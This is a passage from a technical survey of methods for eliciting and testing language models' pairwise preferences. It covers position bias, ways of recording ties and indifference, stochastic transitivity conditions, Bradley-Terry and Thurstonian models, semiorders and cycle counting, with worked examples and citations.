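Counting sampled answers works with any model and records what a user would see. Each answer takes one call, and the result has the sampling error described above. Some replies pick neither option. Chawla and colleagues discarded them, while Zhou and Ackerman counted each one as half a vote for each option. If a model mostly refuses to choose between two items, discarding the refusals leaves a few possibly unrepresentative answers, and splitting them treats refusals as a tie. Yazan avoided both problems by recording refusals as a separate outcome.

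A researcher can calculate the choice probability from a single call, without sampling error, by dividing the first-token probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Some providers return only text, so the researcher has to estimate the probability from repeated samples. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, used exact probabilities for models they could run themselves, but had to draw 20 samples per item from models they could access only through a provider's interface.

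The first token can also differ from the model's full answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that start with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", and replies that start with an "A" that is only an article, as in "A possible answer could be C". The paper proposes that the researcher write the opening of the reply so that the label comes next. This also makes it harder for the model to refuse, so the researcher may miss a refusal worth recording.

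*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings heavily misrepresented the text answers of the chat models it tested. The readings were also more sensitive to prompt format than the text answers were, and the paper considered them especially doubtful on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in Llama2-7b-Chat. Newer models follow formatting instructions more reliably, but researchers can still check for the problem with little effort by adding up the probabilities of the two labels and comparing the first token with complete answers for some of the pairs. Without this check, label probabilities of 2% and 1% would look like a 67% preference after normalizing.

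If the model reasons before it answers, the researcher has to go back to counting its choices. This takes more computation, but the reasoning may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found severe bias mainly in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none when models wrote a long chain of reasoning first. But *GYROval* reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate option bias. A model trained to reason at length may behave differently from one that is only prompted to reason.

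Reasoning can also change the preference itself, since a model may find a reason to break what would otherwise be a tie. Choices with and without reasoning therefore belong in separate records. Yazan turned reasoning off in every call, which may partly explain the high flip rates.

The reply format also affects the size of a preference. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks that ranged from writing a poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, and included "Do nothing". In one version, the models replied freely and another model identified their choice. In the other, a structured format forced them to pick a task. With "Do nothing" set at zero, each task's fitted rating had the same sign for both models and both formats, but the sizes sometimes differed substantially. Both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which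 made those ratings uncertain, but some differences between formats were too large for that uncertainty to explain. Free text also let the models reason before choosing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the forced choice.

The same experiment included options made of two tasks, one after the other. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings, but not perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated sequences of those same tasks below doing nothing. A researcher therefore can't assume that an item's rating will carry over to a bundle that contains it.

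### Recording indifference

To record indifference, a researcher can add an "equal" option, count a pair as tied when the model's choice changes with the order of the options, or count it as tied when the choice probability is near one half. These methods can classify the same pair differently.

Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values should take priority when they conflict, using 16 values that included truthfulness, privacy and creativity. A model could pick either value or give one of two neutral answers, "equal" or "depends". The models gave a neutral answer to between 48.2% and 100% of these questions. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases.

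"Equal" and "depends" should be recorded separately. "Equal" is a tie. "Depends" could reflect a preferential gap, or it could mean that the question was too vague and that a more specific one would get a clear answer. Neither explanation implies that the two values are close.

Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's stated ranking of the values with a "revealed" ranking, which they calculated from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They measured the agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when they allowed neutral answers to the questions about stated values and excluded those answers from the ranking, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. When they also did this for the dilemmas, the correlation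 fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to produce a stable ranking.

The rise suggests that part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from forcing models to choose between values they don't rank. It doesn't prove that the neutral answers were accurate, since removing the least certain comparisons would tend to improve any noisy ranking. Excluding neutral answers may help when the goal is a ranking, but it would ruin a test for a semiorder, because neither of the forbidden four-item patterns can appear without ties.

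The position of the neutral option matters too. In *Mind the Gap*, "equal" was always the third option and "depends" the fourth. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved an "unknown" option through all three positions in a test of social bias. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time in the other positions. Changing only the position switched 7.8% of the items between "unknown" and a definite answer.

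Yazan used the second method and scored a pair as a tie if the two orders had different winners. This needs no extra questions in a counterbalanced design, but one answer per order is weak evidence. A model that picks x 80% of the time in either order would still be scored as having a tie 32% of the time. A model that picks at random would choose the same winner in both orders half the time, so the method would miss a real tie half the time.

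Identifying ties by choice probabilities near one half avoids this, but only with enough answers. A test with 20 answers would miss most 60–40 splits, so failing to detect a preference doesn't establish a tie. Even if the true choice probability is exactly 0.5, a researcher needs about 215 answers for an 80% chance of showing that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An average near one half can also come from firm but opposite preferences under two wordings.

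An indifferent chooser need not split its choices evenly. Someone who doesn't care which of two phone cases to use might always take the nearer one. Ren and colleagues studied this with simulated users. A prompt described a user who either liked or disliked risk and had no preference about how vivid a colour was. The model had to say which phone case the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. Ren and colleagues required only that the choice stay the same when the prompt changed the user's attitude to risk, not that choices split 50–50.

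Five open-weight models often changed their choices even when the prompt said the user was indifferent. Across the models, the choice probability moved by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases. When the prompt instead gave the user a definite taste in colour, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of cases. On another set of questions, the models correctly reported the user's indifference at least 90% of the time but still changed their choices in 515 of 800 evaluations, so missing the instruction does not fully explain the shifts. Experiments on the models' internals traced most of the effect to the point where the models compared the options. When the researchers blocked the models' access to the description of risk at that point, the unwanted shifts shrank by 72% to 88%.

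In this study, the prompt described a character who was indifferent, so the results don't directly show how a model behaves when it is itself indifferent. They do show that a model can accurately report indifference and still choose systematically, and that irrelevant details in the prompt can affect those choices.

### Does "always pick A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that order effects indicate indifference. In an appendix, they argue that a model with no preference may always answer "A" or always answer "B" because the prompt offers no way to answer that the options are equal. Averaging over both orders records such a pair as a 50–50 split, which would be correct if their explanation is right.

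The paper gives three pieces of evidence. A model with no firm preference tends to favor the same label, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across many models, utilities predict held-out choices better after averaging over both orders. In one example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It always picks the car over $1,000 and always picks $10,000 over the car, but when the sum is $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders.

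Position bias alone would produce the same results. Suppose GPT-4o has a fixed bias that adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option is labeled "A", and a slight preference for the car over $3,000 that adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the car. It would then answer "A" 91% of the time when the car is A and 85% of the time when the money is A. If raising the sum to $10,000 gives the money an advantage of 5 in log-odds, the model picks the money at least 95% of the time in both orders. The bias determines the more likely answer only when the preference is weak, and that answer is always "A". In this version of the example, GPT-4o does prefer the car to $3,000, but the bias hides that preference.

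Averaging over both orders of the options improves a utility function's predictions, but that also doesn't show whether a tendency to answer "A" expresses indifference. A utility function has no term for the order of the options, so it can't fit this tendency. Averaging cancels much of the resulting error whether or not the tendency expresses indifference, which is a good reason to average.

Other studies confirm that order matters most when the choice is close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that position had an effect mostly when the two options had similar utility. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured a model's certainty by showing it each option alone, and found that order changed its answers more often when it was less certain. Both explanations predict this pattern.

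Mazeika and colleagues also report that order effects become rare in larger models. But Yazan found that they were still common in Claude Sonnet 5, a recent commercial model, at least when every option was a desirable quality and the model answered without reasoning.

To find out why the model's choices flipped, the researcher can ask about the same pairs again with an explicit "equal" option, in both orders and with the new option in different positions. If the model was using "A" as a substitute for "equal", it should now answer "equal" for the pairs that flipped but not for those with a steady winner. If the cause was position bias, many of the pairs that flipped should keep flipping, or show a consistent winner once the researcher measures and removes the bias. Even a model with position bias might answer "equal" for some close pairs, but the researcher would then have a direct reason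 to record them as ties.

*The Order Effect* (2025) used a suitable format for a different purpose. It asked models which of two answers a human judge would prefer, allowed "No Preference", and swapped the order of the answers. An explicit "no preference" option may not work for every model. When Ren and colleagues added one for their simulated users, either the unwanted shifts remained large or, in OLMo-2-32B, the user's attitude to risk lost most of its effect on the questions it was supposed to influence. A researcher who hasn't made the check can mark flipped pairs as order-dependent and run the later tests twice, once counting those pairs as ties and once excluding them.

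## Stating the hypothesis when choices vary

The axioms for weak orders and semiorders describe fixed preferences, but a language model's answers give choice probabilities. A model that picks x over y 67% of the time hasn't clearly satisfied or broken any axiom. Before testing the axioms, a researcher has to state a rule for how preferences produce choice probabilities. Several rules are possible, and the same data can fit one and contradict another.

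*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the problem with a student who lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places, 30 times for each pair. She always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she is teaching, so she has a transitive ranking of the three places every time she chooses. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, however, and her ranking changes with the building. Over all the choices, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. If each majority is taken to reveal a preference, her preferences form a cycle.

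### One ranking with errors

One hypothesis is that the chooser has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it, but follows it at least half of the time. The researcher then reads x ≽ y as P(x,y) ≥ 1/2, and transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ 1/2.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds for every x, y and z if and only if there is a utility function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when P(x,y) ≥ 1/2, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. This follows from applying the theorem for finite sets to the relation P(x,y) ≥ 1/2. The relation is complete because P(x,y) and P(y,x) add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Weak stochastic transitivity makes it transitive. The counting method still works, with u(x) as the number of items,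 including x itself, that the model picks x over at least half of the time.

This utility function gives the majority choice for each pair but not the size of the majority. If P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 0.95, weak stochastic transitivity still allows P(x,z) to be 0.51.

A researcher can require larger majorities. Wasson and colleagues also tested a "high certainty model", which requires a single ranking where the AI model picks the higher-ranked item at least 90% of the time in every pair. This rules out ties, so an AI model that ranks nine items decisively but splits its answers evenly between two of them fails, even though its preferences form a weak order. The 90% threshold therefore tests for a decisive, strict ranking, which is more than a utility function requires.

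Regenwetter and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat variation as error when the chooser is highly consistent. They find this unsatisfying when choices are close to an even split, because the theory must then allow error rates near 50%.

### A mixture of rankings

The adviser's choices fit another hypothesis, in which the chooser always follows some ranking but not always the same one. If θ(R) is the probability that ranking R is in force, then

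P(x,y) = the sum of θ(R) over all rankings R that place x above y.

The rankings have no ties because the prompt forces a choice. A random utility model produces the same kind of mixture, since each draw gives every item a utility and the utilities order the items.

A mixture can't produce every set of choice probabilities. Any ranking of three items agrees with at most two of the three steps "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", because agreeing with all three would make a cycle. The probabilities of the three steps therefore add up to at most 2. Replacing P(z,x) with 1 − P(x,z) gives the triangle inequality:

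P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's probabilities give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 in this formula. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them, even though they look more orderly than the first adviser's. Any mixture that matched the two 90% figures would have to place the alumni centre above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

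The hypothesis also has a geometric form. With three items, the three choice probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. At each corner of the cube, every probability is 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners are rankings and the other two are cycles. The mixtures fill the solid whose corners are the six rankings. This solid, called the linear ordering polytope, takes up two thirds of the cube, while the region that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity takes up three quarters.

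For up to five items, a set of choice probabilities comes from a mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies every triangle inequality. For six or more, the inequalities are still necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose a model compares six items, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. It always picks each b over the two a's whose numbers differ from its own, and splits its answers evenly on every other pair. These choice probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality, but no mixture of rankings produces them.

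Every ranking in the mixture would have to place each b above the two a's with a different number. In such a ranking, at most one a can be above the b with the same number. If a₁ were above b₁ and a₂ above b₂, then a₁ would be above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂, and b₂ above a₁, which is a cycle. In any such mixture, P(a₁,b₁), P(a₂,b₂) and P(a₃,b₃) can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

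With more than five items, a researcher can instead look for weights on the rankings that reproduce the probabilities. A computer can easily handle the 5,040 rankings of Wasson and colleagues' seven moral principles, but 50 items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings, which is too many to list.

Even when a mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities, they may not determine which rankings are in it. Using xyz half the time and zyx the other half gives a 50–50 split on all three pairs, and so does using all six rankings equally often.

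The cause of the variation also depends on how the researcher collects the answers. Different wordings or chains of reasoning could lead a language model to use different rankings, much as the adviser's ranking changed with her classroom. But when a model answers a fixed prompt with a single token, its probabilities are the same on every draw, so its answers vary only because of random sampling. A mixture of rankings may still fit those probabilities, but that doesn't mean the model switches rankings between draws.

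### Neither hypothesis implies the other

Wasson and colleagues show with two examples that a model can satisfy either weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture hypothesis without satisfying the other. The probabilities are in the order P(x,y), P(y,z), P(x,z).

The probabilities (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) break weak stochastic transitivity, because the majority choices form a cycle. They satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is at most 1. One mixture that produces them uses the ranking xyz 40% of the time and yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time each.

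The probabilities (1, 1, 0.5) break the triangle inequality, since 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 > 1. Wasson and colleagues count them as satisfying the weak condition, because in the ranking xyz the model picks the higher item at least half of the time in every pair. This condition is slightly looser than weak stochastic transitivity when a pair is split evenly. Here P(z,x) = 0.5 and P(x,y) = 1, so weak stochastic transitivity requires P(z,y) ≥ 0.5, but the model never picks z over y. If the last probability is changed to 0.6, the example satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and still breaks the triangle inequality.

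If weak stochastic transitivity fails, no single utility function fits the majority choices, which is what matters to a researcher who wants one number per item. The failure doesn't show that each individual choice came from intransitive preferences.

### Probabilities that rise with the difference in utility

A stronger hypothesis is that the utilities also determine how often the model picks each item. In its usual form,

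P(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, calls this a Fechner model, and the best-known example is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

The Bradley-Terry model requires each item to keep the same score whatever it is compared with. This makes it much more restrictive than the similar-looking formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. The token scores for "A" and "B" can be different for every prompt, so the token formula can produce any probability for any pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the fixed scores mean that odds multiply. If the language model picks x over y at odds of 3 to 1 and y over z at 2 to 1, it must pick x over z at 6 to 1.

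Every model of the form F(u(x) − u(y)) satisfies strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ max{P(x,y), P(y,z)}.

This holds because the two premises make u(x) − u(y) and u(y) − u(z) zero or positive, so their sum, u(x) − u(z), is at least as large as either of them. Since F is increasing, F(u(x) − u(z)) is at least as large as F(u(x) − u(y)) and F(u(y) − u(z)).

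Strong stochastic transitivity has an equivalent form that is easier to check by eye. Ryan proves that it holds exactly when P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 implies P(x,z) ≥ P(y,z) for every z. That is, if the model picks x over y at least half the time, x must do at least as well as y against every other item. When a researcher sorts the table of choice probabilities from the best item to the worst, the probabilities should never fall from left to right along a row or rise down a column.

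Passing this check doesn't show that differences in utility determine the probabilities. Ryan proves that, on a finite set, strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a looser model, P(x,y) = F(u(x), u(y)), in which u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when P(x,y) ≥ 1/2, and the probability never falls as u(x) rises and never rises as u(y) rises. A difference model with strictly increasing F implies more. For example, if P(x,y) ≥ P(z,w), then u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w), which rearranges to u(x) − u(z) ≥ u(y) − u(w), so P(x,z) ≥ P(y,w). Scott and Suppes proved that, for comparisons of differences like these, checking subsets of a fixed size is never enough.

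Strong stochastic transitivity is much harder to satisfy than the weak version. Suppose the majority choices for four items form a strict ranking, and the six majorities have different sizes. Only 16 of the 720 possible orders of size satisfy the strong condition, so if the sizes were random, about one set in 45 would pass.

A model that flips a fair coin for every pair still passes, because all its probabilities are 0.5. These probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model in which every item has the same utility. Coin flips also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture hypothesis. Of the hypotheses so far, only the 90% bar excludes them, so a researcher should report how many pairs have a clear winner along with the test result.

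### Turning probabilities into a semiorder

Suppose a researcher counts x as preferred to y when the model picks x more than 75% of the time, and counts the pair as tied when neither item reaches that level. If P(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y)) with F continuous and strictly increasing, then

P(x,y) > 0.75 exactly when u(x) − u(y) > F⁻¹(0.75).

The threshold is a fixed number, so the preferences form a semiorder. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10.

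The four items used earlier have utilities of 0 for a, 0.6 for b, 1.2 for c and 2.5 for d. These utilities give the following Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Pair | Difference in utility | Probability of picking the higher item |
|---|---|---|
| b and a | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| c and b | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| c and a | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| d and c | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| d and b | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| d and a | 2.5 | 0.92 |

Cutting at 75% gives the same semiorder as before, with a tied to b, b tied to c, and a preference in every other pair. Cutting at 60% lowers the threshold to 0.41, so every pair has a preference, which gives the strict ranking d, c, b, a. Cutting at 90% raises the threshold to 2.20 and leaves only one preference, d over a. The threshold therefore depends on the researcher's choice of cut, even though in the Bradley-Terry model even the smallest difference in utility affects choices.

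Position bias can also change the threshold. Suppose coming first adds 2 to an item's log-odds of being chosen in every pair, and the researcher averages the choice probabilities from the two orders. The average still increases with the difference in utility, so a 75% cutoff still gives a semiorder. But the threshold rises from 1.10 to about 2.07, so some pairs that would have had a winner without the bias now count as ties. If the bias differs from pair to pair, there may be no single threshold.

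If choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, then for any cutoff c of at least 1/2, the relation x ≻ y defined by P(x,y) > c is a semiorder, even if no difference model fits. Scott and Suppes's three axioms follow from Ryan's equivalent form of strong stochastic transitivity.

1. P(x,x) counts as 1/2, so x ≻ x never holds.
2. Suppose x ≻ y and z ≻ w. If P(x,z) ≥ 1/2, then x does at least as well as z against w, so x ≻ w. Otherwise z does at least as well as x against y, so z ≻ y.
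3. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and take any item w. If P(w,y) ≥ 1/2, then w does at least as well as y against z, so w ≻ z. Otherwise y does at least as well as w against x. That means x does at least as well against w as against y, so x ≻ w.

A 2+2 or 3+1 pattern at any cut of 50% or more therefore refutes strong stochastic transitivity, and with it the Bradley-Terry model.

The cuts in this example give a family of semiorders that share one set of utilities. Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, studied several conditions for a family of preference relations to be consistent in roughly this sense and found almost all of them equivalent. The relations could belong to several people, or to one person at different times. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, explains that the 1971 journal version of Roberts's paper also defined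 such families by cutting choice probabilities at different levels, following an idea of Luce's. The 1971 version showed that a generalised form of strong stochastic transitivity is necessary if the family comes from Luce's choice model, which for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model.

Horan built a threshold into the choice probabilities, both in that working paper and in *Stochastic semi-orders* (2021). He argues that Luce's two theories have complementary weaknesses. A semiorder doesn't determine how someone chooses between two tied items, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives even a much worse item some chance of being picked.

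In Horan's model, the chooser first eliminates any option that is clearly worse than another, as determined by a semiorder. The chooser then picks among the remaining options with probabilities proportional to positive values v. For two items, the model gives

P(x,y) = 1 if x ≻ y, and P(x,y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)) if x and y tie.

The second formula is the Bradley-Terry model with v = e^u. Here the threshold is a property of the AI model making the choices, since preferring one item means never picking the other. But a finite number of answers can't show that the AI model would never pick an item.

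These models all describe a forced choice. If the prompt allows "no preference", the hypothesis also needs a probability for that answer.

### When some items are noisier than others

In a Thurstonian model, each item's utility varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, following a normal distribution. If the draws for the two items are independent, then

P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

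where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If every item has the same σ, the denominator is constant, so this is a difference model and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If the standard deviations differ, weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail.

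Suppose three items have these means and standard deviations:

| Item | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 | 0.5 |
| z | −0.1 | 3 |

The formula gives P(x,y) ≈ 0.92, P(y,z) ≈ 0.51 and P(x,z) ≈ 0.64. Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(x,z) to be at least 0.92. The condition fails because z varies so much that x beats it only 64% of the time, despite having a much higher mean.

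Similar failures are common in experiments on people and animals. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which prison inmates had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They correctly picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the other had a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates split evenly between them, so strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 85% in both cases. In another experiment, female túngara frogs choosing between male calls picked call B over A 63% of the time, A over C 84% of the time, and B over C only 69% of the time.

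Both sets of results satisfy an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. Under the same premises as the other two conditions, it requires P(x,z) to be larger than the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z), unless all three are equal. He and Natenzon prove that this holds exactly when the choice probabilities have the form

P(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y)),

where d(x,y) measures how different the two items are and behaves like a distance. The more different the items, the harder they are to compare, and the closer the choice is to an even split.

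The Thurstonian model has this form, with d(x,y) as the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. The difference between x and z is the sum of the differences between x and y and between y and z, so its standard deviation is at most the sum of theirs. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least

[(μ(x) − μ(y)) + (μ(y) − μ(z))] / [d(x,y) + d(y,z)],

which can't be smaller than both of the separate ratios. The argument also works if the utilities are correlated, as they might be for two similar rectangles, provided that no two are perfectly correlated.

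Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but by "random utility model" they mean one in which every item has independent noise from the same distribution. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. A violation therefore refutes the Bradley-Terry model but doesn't show that Mazeika and colleagues' model is wrong.

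Unequal variances can also keep the preferences from forming a semiorder. With moderate stochastic transitivity, any cut at 50% or more still gives transitive strict preferences, because if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both above the cut, so is P(x,z). But the ties may not fit a fixed threshold. We can add an item w to the example, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and cut the probabilities at 75%. The model picks x over y and y over w 92% of the time each, so x ≻ y ≻ w. Item z ties with all three, because the larger choice probability in each pair is below the cut, at 64% with x, 51% with y and 62% with w. This is the 3+1 pattern, which no semiorder allows.

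The 2+2 pattern can also occur. Suppose two items have means of 0.3 and −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two others have means of 1.5 and −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 3. The model picks the better item 80% of the time in the first pair and 76% of the time in the second, but when it compares items from different pairs, the most lopsided split is 72–28. At a 75% cut, even an interval order can't fit these preferences.

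A forbidden pattern in a model's choices might therefore mean only that some items are noisier than others. In that case, a utility function still gives the majority choices, and each item still has a single mean utility, but the difference in mean utility needed for a 75% majority depends on the pair.

The table below compares the hypotheses. The last column shows what each implies about P(x,z) if P(x,y) = 0.6 and P(y,z) = 0.8. The conditions for refuting a hypothesis apply to the true choice probabilities, so refuting one with estimates from a sample also requires a statistical test.

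| Hypothesis | What it permits | What refutes it | P(x,z) in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Majorities of any size that follow one ranking, with ties | Majority choices that don't form a ranking with ties, such as a cycle | More than 0.5 |
| One ranking with a 90% bar | Rare departures from one strict ranking | A pair with no 90% winner, or a cycle | None allowed, since 0.6 and 0.8 are below the bar |
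| Mixture of rankings | Rankings that vary between answers, including majority cycles | P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) > 1, or another broken inequality with six or more items | At least 0.4 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | Pairs that are harder to compare than others, as in a Thurstonian model with unequal variances | P(x,z) no larger than the smaller of two majorities, P(x,y) and P(y,z), unless all three are equal | More than 0.6 |
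| Strong stochastic transitivity | Any probabilities that rise with one item's utility and fall with the other's | P(x,z) smaller than the larger of two majorities, P(x,y) and P(y,z) | At least 0.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | Only probabilities given by the logistic formula | Odds that don't multiply | 0.857 |
| Semiorder at a 75% cut | Ties that aren't transitive | A 2+2 or 3+1 pattern, or x ≻ y and y ≻ z without x ≻ z | At least 0.25 |

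## Testing whether the choices fit a single ranking

A researcher can start by recording which item the model picks more often in each pair, or a tie if the split is exactly even. These majority choices fit a single ranking if they form a weak order, and a cycle proves that they don't.

### Looking for cycles

Transitivity is a condition on three items at a time, so when the data cover every pair, the researcher only needs to check each set of three (a triad). Any longer cycle implies a violation in at least one triad. Suppose a model prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. If it prefers c to a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if it prefers a to c, then a, c and d form one. If a and c tie, both triads violate transitivity.

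When there are no ties, the number of wins for each item is enough to count the cycles. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads. For n items, the number of cyclic triads is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items.

*JEV versus LLMs* applied this kind of count to the decision model Jev, which compared every pair in a set of 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 (0.8%) were cyclic. Statisticians often convert such a count into Kendall's coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triads divided by the largest possible number. For 80 items that maximum is 21,320, so Jev's coefficient is 0.97. Coin flips would produce about 20,540 cyclic triads and a coefficient close to zero.

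If some pairs are missing, checking triads can miss a cycle. In the example with four items, without the pairs a–c and b–d, no triad has all three answers, but the cycle through all four items remains, so no ranking fits. The shortest-path procedure for semiorders finds such cycles if the researcher sets the threshold to zero, so that tied items must have equal utilities and a preferred item's utility must be at least 1 higher than the other's.

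*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a related tool, the Hodge decomposition, which uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. It splits the preferences into a part that follows a global ranking, a part that comes from cyclic triads, and a part that comes from longer cycles that can't be broken down into triads. When every pair has an answer, the last part is zero.

### Why cycle counts mislead

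The number of cycles depends heavily on how many answers each majority is based on. Suppose a chooser follows the ranking xyz, but only 60% of the time in each pair. A researcher who asks about each pair once will see the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. So 24% of triads will be cycles, compared with 25% if every answer were a coin flip. With one answer per pair, a chooser who follows a ranking with probability p in every pair produces cycles at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 9% for p = 0.9 and about 1% for p = 0.99.

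A chooser with transitive preferences can even produce more cycles than coin flips would. The adviser in the previous section, who always walked to the nearest meeting place, chose each step of the cycle two thirds of the time. If the three answers come from separate, randomly chosen days, they form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third, compared with one quarter for coin flips.

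More answers per pair reduce this noise, but the cycle count is still a poor measure of how far a record is from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items, numbered from 0 to 101, where the chooser prefers the higher number in every pair but one. The record has one cycle if the exception is the pair 0 and 2, but 100 cycles if it is the pair 0 and 101. In both cases, changing one answer would restore the ranking.

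Many studies of language models report cycle counts anyway, especially for models that judge which of two texts is better. Zhao and colleagues found poor transitivity in 2024 models. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures of a model's consistency: transitivity, giving the same verdict when the options swap places, and giving the opposite verdict when the question is negated.

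In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models judge long answers to questions, asking for each judgment three times at temperature zero and keeping the majority. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of all triads, but the baseline for these rates is probably 50%. Jahan and colleagues treat a triad as untestable when the first two answers already make a cycle impossible, for example because B beats both A and C. In the remaining triads, the first two answers form a chain, so a coin flip for the third would complete a cycle half the time.

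Other studies report similar rates. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the index of transitivity ranged from 0.957 to 1. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on film recommendations. They violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases. When choosing from larger sets, they violated independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59% of cases. This axiom requires that adding a third film should not change which of two films ranks higher. A ranking that fits a model's pairwise choices may therefore fail to predict what it picks from a longer list.

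These rates can be compared across studies only if we know how close the items were. As *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes, researchers have long known that cycles are common among near-equal alternatives. Jev's choices were also least stable on close pairs. Swapping the options changed the winner in 11.5% of pairs where Jev gave its chosen option a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 0.95. Almost any model that reads the options will therefore produce few cycles on a list of widely spaced items.

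### Testing the probabilities

The hypotheses in the previous section concern choice probabilities, and observed proportions can break a condition by chance even when the true probabilities satisfy it. The researcher therefore has to test whether the answers are consistent with true probabilities that meet the conditions. This requires one test that covers all the inequalities together, because testing each pair separately makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one.

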